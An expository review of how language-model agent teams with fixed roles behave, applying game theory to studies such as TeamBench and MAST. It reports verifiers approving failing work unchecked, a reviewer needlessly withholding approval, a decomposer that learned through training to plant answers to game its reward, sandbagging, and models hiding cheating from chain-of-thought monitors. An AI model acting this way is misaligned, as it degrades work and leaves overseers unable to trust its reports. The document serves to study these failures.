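# Strategic and Unintended Behaviour of Language-Model Agents in Teams with Fixed Roles

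## Fixed roles, payoffs and what makes behaviour strategic

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading messages, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and acting on the results to pursue a goal. Developers often combine several agents into a team and give each a fixed role, such as planning, doing the work or judging the result. Such teams do not always behave as their designers intended. An agent may do another agent's job, skip its own, or pass work that it should have stopped. Sometimes this happens because the agent cannot do better, repeats a pattern from its training, or follows a badly worded prompt literally. In other cases, the behaviour raises the agent's score. Distinguishing this last case from the others requires some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

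### The repair team

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. One model can therefore fill every role in a team, with a different prompt and different tools in each.

Suppose the checkout page of a web shop crashes whenever a customer types a discount code with a space in it. The bug report adds that some old discount codes contain spaces and must keep working, which nobody could guess from the code. A planner reads the report and writes a plan. An executor changes the code and runs the tests. A verifier compares the result with the report and approves or rejects it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around these three roles. It has 851 task templates,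 650 of them adapted from bug reports in open-source projects such as Django and NumPy.

A role in such a team can fix an agent's task, information, permissions and payoff. In TeamBench, the planner and the verifier read the full requirements, while the executor sees a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. Only the executor can change the code. The verifier can look at the code and the executor's logs, but can write only messages and the final verdict. A role is enforced when access controls, and not just the prompt, set these limits. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Experimenters may show it in the prompt or use it as a reward in training. Many working teams have no separate payoffs, only a score for the team's joint product.

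A developer who turns an executor into a verifier usually changes its task, what it reads and its tools at the same time, and may not notice doing so. A change in the agent's behaviour could then come from any of the three.

A persona is a written description of who the agent is and what it cares about, such as "You review code for a bank and you take pride in catching errors." It doesn't change what the agent may read or do, or its payoff. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) studied personas and payoffs separately in an environmental policy game with four players, an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Every agent kept its role label and options throughout. The researchers added or removed the description of the stakeholder's motives, and separately showed or hid the table of payoffs. This kind of design lets researchers test whether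 an agent is following its description or its payoff, which they can't do with a prompt that mixes the two.

Assigning roles by prompt goes back to systems such as CAMEL (2023), MetaGPT (2024) and ChatDev (2024). ChatDev applied it to software development. Kim and colleagues point out that when roles exist only in the prompt, one dominant agent can take over all of them.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

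A game with two players and two choices each is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. A producer can make a product by a clean method or a polluting one. A buyer can pay more for green goods or buy whatever is cheap. These are the industrialist's and the citizen's options in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, but the payoffs here are invented and the other two players are omitted. Each cell lists the producer's payoff first and the buyer's second.

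| | Buyer: green | Buyer: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Producer: clean** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Producer: pollute** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others', so no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The team optimum is the set of choices with the highest total payoff.

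The top left cell, where both get 3, is not an equilibrium because the producer can get 4 by switching to polluting. The buyer could also gain by switching, but one such gain is enough to rule out a cell. At bottom left, the buyer gets 1 and would get 2 by buying cheap. At top right, the producer gets 1 and would get 2 by polluting. At bottom right, a producer who switches to clean production falls from 2 to 1, and so does a buyer who switches to green. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this remaining cell is the only equilibrium. Random mixtures of the two choices do not add another, because polluting beats clean production by one point whatever the buyer does, and buying cheap beats buying green by one point whatever the producer does.

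The team optimum is the cell we started from, with a total payoff of 6. The equilibrium has a total of 4, the lowest in the table. A game with this ordering of payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same payoffs could apply to the repair team, where the executor can be careful or hasty and the verifier thorough or cursory. Each would then gain by leaving the effort to the other. A real team may not have these payoffs, but if it does, the designer's good intentions will not make the careful outcome stable.

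### A test for strategic behaviour

Suppose an agent in the producer's role pollutes. Polluting is its best response, but it might have polluted anyway because it always picks the second option or because it misread the table. A single choice that fits the payoffs is therefore weak evidence of strategic behaviour. Behaviour is strategic if it changes with payoffs, information or beliefs about others in the direction that serves the agent, so identifying it requires evidence of what the agent would have done had these been different.

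*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents themselves in roughly this way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) seeks to distinguish strategic agents from agents that follow a fixed rule. It calls a pattern of choice strategic if it sometimes changes when only the other players' payoffs change, and if it also changes somehow when an action that was best for the agent in every case becomes clearly worse than another. The second condition is deliberately weak because any change satisfies it, so an agent that reacted to its payoffs by harming itself more could still count as strategic. This is why the definition above also requires the change to serve the agent.

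A fine of 2 points for polluting applies the test to the producer. The fine lowers its payoffs in the bottom row from 4 and 2 to 2 and 0, so clean production becomes its best response whatever the buyer does. A strategic producer will switch to clean production, while one that pollutes out of habit will keep polluting despite the fine.

Cooperative agents need the same scrutiny. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a max-welfare rule, under which an agent plays its part in whichever outcome has the largest total payoff. A producer following this rule chooses clean both before and after the fine. It considers the other player's payoff and aims for the best team outcome, but it is not strategic by their criterion, because its own losses affect its choice only if they change which outcome has the largest total. A producer that simply chose whatever sounded environmentally friendly would behave the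 same way in this game. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to raise the total payoff for polluting above the total for clean production and see which producer switches to polluting.

Multiplying every payoff by ten is a poor test of strategic behaviour because it leaves all best responses unchanged. A perfectly strategic agent has no reason to act differently, though an imperfect one may. Wright and Leyton-Brown set out a standard model of noisy choice, the quantal best response, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its payoff times a precision λ. An agent that follows this model makes fewer errors when each error loses it more points. In the table above, polluting is always worth one point more than the alternative, so the producer pollutes with probability 1/(1 + e^−λ), which is 73% when λ = 1. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the probability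 rises above 99.9%, and if they are divided by ten, it drops to about 52%.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs at a tenth of the baseline, at the baseline and at ten times the baseline. Cooperation varied with the stakes, which is compatible with noisy best response. It also differed between English and Vietnamese versions of the same game. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so they cannot explain this second difference. The most likely explanation is what the models had learned in training.

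### Why a verifier approves a broken repair

In the web shop example, the executor stops the crash by making the checkout refuse any code that contains a space. This breaks the old discount codes, which the bug report expressly ruled out. The verifier has read the report but still approves the fix.

Verifiers often make this kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues compared verdicts with the results of an automatic grading script and found that verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that the script failed, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. These figures exclude runs in which the verifier gave no verdict. Counting those runs as non-approvals lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. Verifiers rejected fewer than 19% of the submissions that passed, so their verdicts carried some information but were strongly biased towards approval. In 384 of the wrong approvals, the researchers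 found verifiers that never opened the executor's evidence, repeated the executor's claim to have finished, or edited the code themselves instead of judging it. The benchmark did not test for motive, so a verifier that never opened the evidence may have been saving effort or may have been bad at using its tools.

The verifier may simply be unable to connect the line about old codes with the change in front of it. Researchers can test for this by making the job easier while leaving the payoffs alone, for example by giving the verifier a failing test for an old code or asking it directly whether "SPRING 10" still works. If it still approves the change, it probably lacks the competence to do the job. If it now rejects the change, it could at least use the fact once it was made obvious. Researchers can be too quick to pass over incapacity as an explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield,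 Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research on covert scheming by AI systems, cites a chess study whose definition of hacking included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

Habit is harder to see because it can look like a preference. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that open-weight models playing simple matrix games favoured certain action letters, which partly explained their poor choices. A verifier may favour "approve" in the same way, or may lean towards agreeing with any confident report. Experimenters can test for these habits by changing details that should not affect the verdict. They can ask whether the repair contains a fault, so that "yes" means rejection, swap the order of the two options, or have the executor report in a hesitant tone.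 If the verdict flips under such changes, it was not based on the repair.

The verifier may simply have been following its prompt. A line such as "do not hold up the release over minor issues" would be enough to explain its behaviour, and deleting that line would test the explanation. Summerfield and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The experimenters had instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues argue that this result cannot rule out the much less alarming hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions.

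A verifier may also approve faulty repairs for strategic reasons. Suppose it earns 1 point for each repair it approves, loses L points if someone later finds a fault in that repair, and earns nothing for a rejection. If it puts the probability of a fault at q, and a fraction c of faults are eventually found, an approval is worth 1 − qcL on average. Approving is the best response as long as q is below 1/(cL). If every fault is found and L = 2, the verifier should approve any repair it thinks is more likely sound than faulty, and many of its approvals will be wrong even if it makes no mistakes. If L = 10 and every fault is still found, it should approve only when it puts the chance of a fault below 10%.

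The formula also predicts how a strategic verifier will respond to changes in its incentives and information. It will approve fewer repairs if the penalty rises, or if it is told that this executor is often careless (which raises q) or that an engineer will audit every approved repair (which raises c). If it is rewarded for rejections instead, it should start rejecting good repairs. A verifier can be strategic and still be unable to judge code. Such a verifier may respond to these changes by rejecting more repairs of every kind, but it will not get better at picking out the bad ones.

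Mentioning an audit may simply hint to the verifier that it should take care. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as mentioning an audit of another team's repairs that has no consequence for this verifier. If approvals drop just as far in the control, the drop is due to the hint rather than the payoff.

Obedience and strategy cannot always be separated. If the prompt contains both the points table and an order to maximise points, a verifier that approves doubtful repairs is both obeying and behaving strategically. One can test for strategy by keeping the order fixed and changing the table; if the verdicts follow the points, the behaviour counts as strategic. The source of the goal does not affect this test, but it matters for deciding whom to blame and for predicting whether an agent would do the same without the order. Summerfield and colleagues draw a related distinction between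 capability, which is what a system can do, for example on instruction, and propensity, which is its tendency to attempt it. Most experiments that give an agent its payoffs and tell it to maximise them are better evidence of capability than of propensity.

A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because an agent may hardly react to a change in payoffs even if it is, in some loose sense, trying to score well. Sobotka and colleagues estimated what their models had worked out about an opponent, and calculated that acting optimally on those estimates would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. The models had useful information but failed to turn it into good choices. Failing the test shows only that the behaviour did not respond to incentives on that occasion, and a more capable successor in the same role might respond.

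### What written reasoning can establish

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can suggest that a model's behaviour is strategic, but it may not settle the question. For example, if the verifier writes "the old codes fail, but rejecting earns me nothing" and then approves, it appears to have approved because of the payoff.

A model's statements about a situation can be less accurate than the information in its internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in matrix games, a poker variant and a game of hidden identities. They trained simple linear predictors, called probes, on the model's internal activity to recover facts that the player could not observe, such as the opponent's card, and also asked the model for the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers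 in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, which required a different and cruder kind of probe. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it when choosing an action.

A model's statements can also differ from its actions. van Duijn and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap and describe an experiment by Elif Akata and others in which GPT-4 could explain that two players with opposed preferences should take turns, but did not do so when it played. Summerfield and colleagues add that researchers dispute whether a written chain of thought reflects the computation behind an answer at all. They also mention models that appear to have learned to leave cheating out of their chains of thought after developers began monitoring them for it.

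The verifier's text is still useful evidence. If a verifier writes "the old codes fail" and then approves, it probably did not just overlook the failure. Its remark about earning nothing is a good reason to suspect that the payoff influenced the approval. This can be tested by rewarding correct rejections and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does not, the reason the verifier gave was not what led it to approve.

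## Keeping to a role and stepping outside it

An agent can go wrong in a role in two ways. A role breach is doing another role's work, as the web shop's verifier would if it noticed that old discount codes no longer worked and rewrote the checkout itself. An agent commits a role failure when it holds a role without performing it, for example if the verifier approves the repair without opening the executor's test logs. Both can happen in one run, because a verifier that is busy rewriting code may never judge it.

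Neither term implies a motive, and a breach can help. If the verifier's rewrite is good, the shop gets a working checkout, but nobody has independently reviewed the verifier's code.

### How often agents leave their roles

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure, based on a study of seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. Cemri and colleagues derived the types from 150 transcripts and published a labelled dataset of more than 1,600. One type, "disobey role specification", roughly corresponds to role breach. Missing verification and incorrect verification are role failures.

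*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists failure rates under MAST's headings and presents them as coming from its own agents' runs. The rate is 1.5% for disobeying the role specification, 8.2% for missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% for incorrect verification. By these figures, agents do their own jobs badly far more often than they do another agent's job. The list omits one of the 14 types and adds up to 87.6%, so the percentages are probably shares of all the failures found, not of runs.

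That ranking may not hold for current teams. MAST dates from 2025, and Cemri and colleagues used it to analyse the failures of GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which newer models have since overtaken. The roles in those frameworks existed only in prompts, and annotators will find few violations of a loosely written role because it forbids very little. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also points out that MAST's teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It treats agents' probing of their surroundings as a sharper form of role disobedience that arises when agents answer to different owners.

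### What each role adds in TeamBench

TeamBench allows a closer look because Kim and colleagues enforced its roles by running each agent in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools its role allows. The planner cannot see the code. The verifier cannot run anything, so it depends on the executor's logs for test results. To measure what each role contributes, the researchers ran the same tasks with some roles removed.

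| Condition | Reads the full requirements | Edits the code | Gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | the single agent | the single agent | the single agent |
| Restricted | nobody | the single agent | nobody |
| Full team | planner, verifier | executor | verifier |
| No planner | verifier | executor | verifier |
| No verifier | planner | executor | nobody |

A submission's score is the percentage of the grading script's checks that it passes. With Gemini-3 Flash in every role on 155 tasks, the full team scored only 0.5 points higher on average than the solo agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the planner to a team without one raised the score by 2.4 points, and removing the verifier from the full team raised it by 5.5 points.

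The team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent on the fifth of tasks where the solo agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the solo agent scored highest. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Sorting tasks by solo score puts the solo agent's unlucky runs in the bottom group and its lucky runs in the top one, so any second attempt will tend to score higher in the bottom group and lower in the top one.

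The planners mostly did their job. Kim and colleagues identified the terms in the requirements that the solution depended on and, across 792 runs, found 79% of them in the planners' messages. Only 24% appeared in the executors' tool inputs or outputs. An executor can act on an instruction without repeating its words, so 24% is a lower bound on how many of the terms the executors acted on, but it suggests that more gets lost after the planner writes its messages than before.

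When removing a verifier improves results, the verifier's interventions must have caused the harm, because any faulty work it approved would have gone out without it anyway. In one task, adapted from a Django bug report, the executor had a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the executor overcorrected and broke a test that had been passing. In another task, which involved a build in several programming languages, the verifier helped by rejecting two attempts that broke the build. That team passed every check, while the solo agent scored 0.45 out of 1.

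### Verifiers that approve failing work

The 49.4% rate of wrong approvals described earlier comes from a separate set of runs, in which Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three models to the three roles. In 778 of the 1,083 runs with a verdict, the submission failed the grading script. The verifiers approved 384 of these failed submissions.

| Verifier | Failing submissions approved | Passing submissions rejected |
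|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |

Gemini-3 Flash approved 77% of the bad submissions and 81% of the good ones, so its verdict barely depended on the quality of the work. GPT-5.4 Mini approved a third of the bad submissions, but it did distinguish good submissions from bad ones.

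Another 942 runs ended without a verdict because of software errors, time limits or verifiers that never finished. Including them lowers the rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720), which is a fair measure of how often the team delivers bad work marked as approved. The 49.4% rate measures the quality of the verdicts in runs that had one. On a subset of tasks with grading scripts that the researchers had audited, the rate was 38.7%, so faulty scripts may explain some of the apparent errors but not most of them.

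The frequency of the three patterns of wrong approval varied by model. Haiku 4.5 was the most likely to approve without opening the executor's evidence, and Gemini-3 Flash was the most likely to repeat the executor's claim that the work was finished. In the third pattern, a model edited the code instead of judging it, so it both stepped outside its role and failed to do the job it was assigned.

TeamBench does not show that the verifiers gained anything by approving work. Their prompt mentions no reward, and the researchers never varied a payoff, so the experiment cannot pass the test for strategic behaviour. Testing whether reward drives approval, for example between paired agents that sign off each other's work, would take a different experiment. The prompt also told the verifiers to check every requirement and to pass the work only if all were satisfied, so they were not approving work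 because of lenient instructions.

Incapacity and habit remain as possible explanations, and their proportions may differ between models. To audit the grading scripts, Kim and colleagues asked the same three models, now outside the team, to judge 285 finished runs using the requirements, a summary of the work and the original verifier's statement. The scripts had passed 14% of these runs. Gemini-3 Flash passed 53%, so its leniency does not depend on being in a team. Haiku 4.5 passed only 11%, which suggests that it can judge such work more strictly than it did as a verifier, when it often skipped the evidence. However, these were not the same runs it had judged in that role.

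Human verifiers also approved work too readily. In a pilot study with 11 three-person teams under the same role separation, they passed every submission, although the submissions met only 60% of the grader's checks on average.

### Reviewers that withhold approval

A verifier can also fail by refusing to approve. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer on competition mathematics and college science problems. The reviewer is a verifier that also controls submission. When it approves an answer, the team submits it to an outside evaluator that has the solution and returns either a pass or a fail with a hint. If the reviewer declines, the team discusses the problem for another cycle without any outside information. Each team has six cycles.

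The comparison team had the same three agents in the same order, all running on the same model, but every agent got the same prompt, which asked it to continue the work and state its current answer. The third agent still decided when to submit. Role prompts changed who did what. Without them, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first cycles on the mathematics problems, compared with at most 12% with them. The division of labour did not make the first submitted answer more accurate.

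With gemma-4 as the model, roles made the team less likely to recover from a wrong first answer. The team with roles eventually solved 22% of the problems it had first got wrong, compared with 61% for the team without roles. The team with roles also submitted fewer answers per failed problem (1.27, compared with 3.20). In 84 of its 316 failures, the reviewer never approved anything, so the team never received a hint.

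The reviewer's prompt forbade approval in the cycle right after a failed submission, but that rule applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles, when it could approve, it still declined 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the team without roles. Yang and colleagues then kept every role prompt unchanged but submitted the answer in each cycle whatever the reviewer said. On 400 problems, the share of failures the team recovered rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

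This was a single exploratory run with one model, and its setup favours frequent submission because feedback was free and always right. If each submission cost money, or a wrong answer did harm, a cautious reviewer could be useful. In Yang's experiments, the reviewer had no payoff of its own to gain from caution, and its caution made the team do worse, so there is little reason to read the refusals as strategic. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to critique will search for flaws, which would make the refusals a side effect of the role prompt.

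The TeamBench verifiers and these reviewers therefore erred in opposite directions. The models, tasks, prompts and consequences of refusing all differed. Nobody has yet run the same models in both setups, which would be needed to tell which difference matters.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the solutions the same and changed only the reviewer. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers each judged the same solutions, and the executor could revise each rejected solution once.

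| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The executor's own model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The reviewer that caught the most errors did not help the most. When the executor's own model acted as reviewer, it rejected 18 correct answers. The executor ignored the criticism in 15 of these cases and kept its correct answer. In the other three, it followed the criticism and changed to a wrong answer. If it had followed the criticism more often, self-review would have left the team worse off than no review.

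As a reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B approved almost everything and changed none of the final answers. It can solve almost none of these problems itself, so inability is a simpler explanation than lack of effort, and rewarding it for catching errors would be unlikely to help.

Tanveer presents the study as a pilot, and the gap in final accuracy between gpt-oss-20b and self-review could be due to chance. The study's title also overstates what can be concluded from three reviewers. Each reviewer came from a different model family, so the results cannot separate the effect of general capability from that of other differences between the models. Models are also better at some roles than others. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that on a software repair benchmark, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points higher than teams made up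 of either model alone would at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points lower than such teams. A model may therefore perform poorly because the designer gave it the wrong role.

### Prescribed roles in larger groups

When only three agents work in a fixed order, how they are organised cannot make much difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. A second prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, one agent was the CEO and assigned work to the others.

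Anthropic reports that the choice of prompt made little difference. All three prompts led to bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for human players. The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because agents in the same group stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their changes.

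This is weak evidence about role-keeping. If every game is bad, the benefits of better organisation are hard to detect, and Anthropic's figures for merging and sharing are averages over the three prompts. The figures also do not show whether the agents obeyed the CEO or whether the play testers tested anything. The experiment does suggest that naming roles in a prompt will not make a group succeed if its members cannot yet do the work or combine it.

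### Breaches that raise the score

The breaches described so far brought no visible benefit. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, created one that does. In their team, which answers multi-step questions, a decomposer reads the question and supporting passages and splits it into simpler questions, which a much weaker model, the solver, answers. The researchers trained the decomposer by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to reward, and rewarded it only if the solver's final answer was correct.

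The decomposer learned to put the answer into its questions, so the solver only had to copy it out. The share of questions containing the answer rose from 14% before training to 60% afterwards. The team's accuracy also rose, and anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the team had become better at dividing up problems.

To hold the decomposer to its role, Cao and colleagues measured what the role prompt does to the model's choice of each next word or word fragment v:

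u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

A positive u means that the role prompt makes v more likely. The researchers added a penalty for changing these values relative to one another during training. The model could still improve at the task, but the role prompt had to keep pushing it in the same directions. The penalty removed 86% of the gain in accuracy. Some of that loss may have come from blocking legitimate learning too, but an analysis of the training updates suggested that the penalty mainly steered them away from the breach.

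This is an unintended strategy, since the decomposer earned reward during training in a way the designers did not want. The trained decomposer may now plant answers out of habit rather than choosing to each time, in which case it might continue even with a solver strong enough not to need them. Replacing the solver with a stronger one after training would help test this.

### What enforcement changes

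File permissions would not have stopped the decomposer, which planted the answers in messages it was supposed to send, but they can stop a verifier from editing code. Kim and colleagues tested how much that matters on 25 TeamBench tasks, with three model families and two variants of each task. In the first condition, the roles existed only in the prompts, and the agents shared their tools and message history. In the second, each agent had its own permissions and message history. The third combined separate permissions with a shared history. Of the 450 planned runs, 400 were valid.

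Teams with prompt-only roles passed 42.7% of tasks and teams with enforced roles passed 40.5%, a difference well within chance. Under enforcement, verifiers' attempts to edit the code fell from 256 to 72, and those 72 could not succeed because verifiers had no write access. However, executors did their own planning 416 times, up from 261. The overall share of turns that broke a role rule hardly changed, from 6.4% to 6.2%.

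The drop from 256 to 72 is weaker evidence than it looks because one run can contribute many attempts, and the planned test of role compliance was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It's also unclear whether the permissions were responsible. Enforcement removed the shared history too, and executors may have planned more because they could no longer read the planner's messages. The third condition should have settled this, but it lost 48 of its 150 runs, mostly to a usage limit on one model. Its pass rate was higher than in the other two conditions if the missing runs are excluded (48.0%) and lower than in both if they count as failures (32.7%).

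Yang and colleagues enforced roles through the message format. The planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer, so it never gave one. A model that judged a sample of these runs still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first cycles, because the planner could do the whole calculation and leave out only the result. The forms also kept 8% to 17% of runs from finishing, because an agent repeatedly produced invalid messages. With those runs counted as wrong, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for one model and did not change significantly for the other two. Excluding them would have shown a gain for all three models, but it would have ignored failures that the enforcement caused.

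Enforcing roles determines which agents can change the code and which can issue a verdict. It cannot make a verifier open the logs or a reviewer recognise a correct proof, and it does not stop an agent from thinking through another agent's job. A designer may still want enforcement even if the pass rate stays the same, because it prevents an agent from approving code it partly wrote, which can happen when roles are set only by prompts.

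## Following the assigned role against the payoff or against other agents

The web shop's verifier might be prompted to take pride in catching errors but earn one point for every repair it approves. If the checkout is still broken, rejecting the repair fits its persona but approving it earns the point. Agents in a team can also have conflicting assignments, so that one can succeed only if the others fail. Experiments on both kinds of conflict have produced striking results, but some of these are weaker evidence than they seem.

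### Personas and payoffs in an environmental game

Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game has four agents, each with two options. The government can regulate or not, the industrialist can use clean or polluting production, the citizen can choose green or cheap goods, and the activist can campaign or save its resources. A payoff table lists what each agent gets from each of the 16 combinations.

The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with a payoff table and a short story about a situation such as a debt crisis or a corporate scandal. In 41 of them, which I'll call green scenarios, all four agents choosing the green option is a Nash equilibrium, but all four choosing the harmful option is not. In the other 12, the tragedy scenarios, the reverse is true. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each doing what benefits them most.

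All four agents ran on the same model and chose once, without seeing the others' choices. Each scenario ran five times per condition, which gives 205 green runs and 60 tragedy runs for each cell below. The figures are percentages of runs that ended in an equilibrium.

| Model and scenario type | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
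|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, green | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, green | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B, green | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, green | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, tragedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tragedy | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B, tragedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tragedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agents had personas, only 4 of 480 tragedy runs reached an equilibrium, and none did when the agents could see the payoffs. When the agents had no personas and could see the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached an equilibrium in 65% and 90% of runs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs.

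### Why the personas may not be responsible

The jump to 90% could come from removing the persona or from adding an instruction to follow payoffs, because the researchers made both changes at once. Agents without a persona were told that they were players in a strategic game and should choose based on the payoff information and, according to the paper's appendix, that they should reason about best responses. One of the alternative persona prompts would help separate the two effects, because it kept the persona and told agents to maximise their numerical payoff. But the researchers report the results of the alternative prompts only as the number of distinct outcomes per scenario, 2.2 to 2.4 on average, which does not show how this instruction affected the agents' choices.

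In the green scenarios, showing payoffs to Qwen-32B agents without personas lowered the rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. With personas, it fell only from 89.3% to 74.6%. The paper's introduction attributes the larger fall to both removing personas and showing payoffs, but the agents had no personas in either condition.

This fall is hard to reconcile with Qwen-32B following payoffs once it had no persona. The payoffs in green scenarios support the green outcome, so an agent that used them well should have reached an equilibrium more often after seeing them. A model that picks the selfish-sounding option whenever it reads that it is in a strategic game would do very well in the tragedy scenarios and badly in the green ones, which matches the table. Alternatively, the green equilibria may have been harder to find. In the debt crisis scenario, polluting gives the industrialist a payoff of at least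 9.5 and clean production gives at most 3, so the industrialist can choose without considering the other agents. Some green scenarios, by contrast, may require an agent to trust that the others will go green too.

The measure also exaggerates changes in individual behaviour, because one agent's deviation is usually enough to prevent an equilibrium. If four agents each independently make the equilibrium choice 80% of the time, all four make it in 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs. On the same assumptions, and with a single equilibrium per scenario, Qwen-32B's fall from 96.1% to 16.6% would correspond to a smaller but still large fall for each agent, from 99% to 64%.

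A whole-team equilibrium rate of 0% is even harder to interpret, because it could come from one agent that always follows its role or from four agents that all ignore their payoffs. If the activist always campaigns, the team never reaches the tragedy equilibrium, even if the other three follow their payoffs perfectly. This is plausible because not all the personas conflict with the payoffs in these scenarios. The activist's persona includes a warning that silence risks losing momentum, while the industrialist's describes a preference for profitability and flexibility. In one tragedy run with both persona and payoffs, Qwen-7B's industrialist chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14 as its reason.

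Other results from the same experiment suggest that agents with personas did react to payoffs. All four agents chose green in 28% to 58% of tragedy runs when payoffs were hidden, depending on the model, but this never happened with any model when payoffs were shown. The paper's title, *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, is therefore too strong, even though the agents did not settle on an equilibrium when they saw the payoffs.

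The paper also reports that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green. The design makes this result nearly inevitable, because almost all of these equilibria came from green scenarios, where the tragedy outcome cannot be an equilibrium. The paper's counts of equilibrium types are also unreliable. One table lists no tragedy outcomes for Qwen-32B in the same condition where 54 of 60 tragedy runs ended in equilibrium.

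Finally, the options kept names such as "pollute" and "campaign" in every condition, so even an agent without a persona had a hint about which choice sounded responsible. Calling the options A and B would remove that hint.

### Trained prosociality as an alternative

Developers train models to be helpful and considerate, and this may make them *prosocial* in games, meaning that they tend to give weight to how others fare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of 25 models, notes that earlier work found models cooperating more and making more generous offers than equilibrium predicts. A prosocial agent might refuse to pollute regardless of its persona.

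Such an agent could even be behaving strategically. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player values the other's payoff at a fraction α of its own. In the first section's producer and buyer example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 1. If the buyer goes green, clean production is worth 3 + 3α to the producer, and polluting is worth 4 + α. If the buyer goes cheap, clean production is worth 1 + 4α and polluting 2 + 2α. In both cases, clean production is at least as good once α reaches ½. Two players with α above ½ will therefore cooperate in equilibrium, but an observer who looks only at the printed payoffs will record that they failed to reach an equilibrium.

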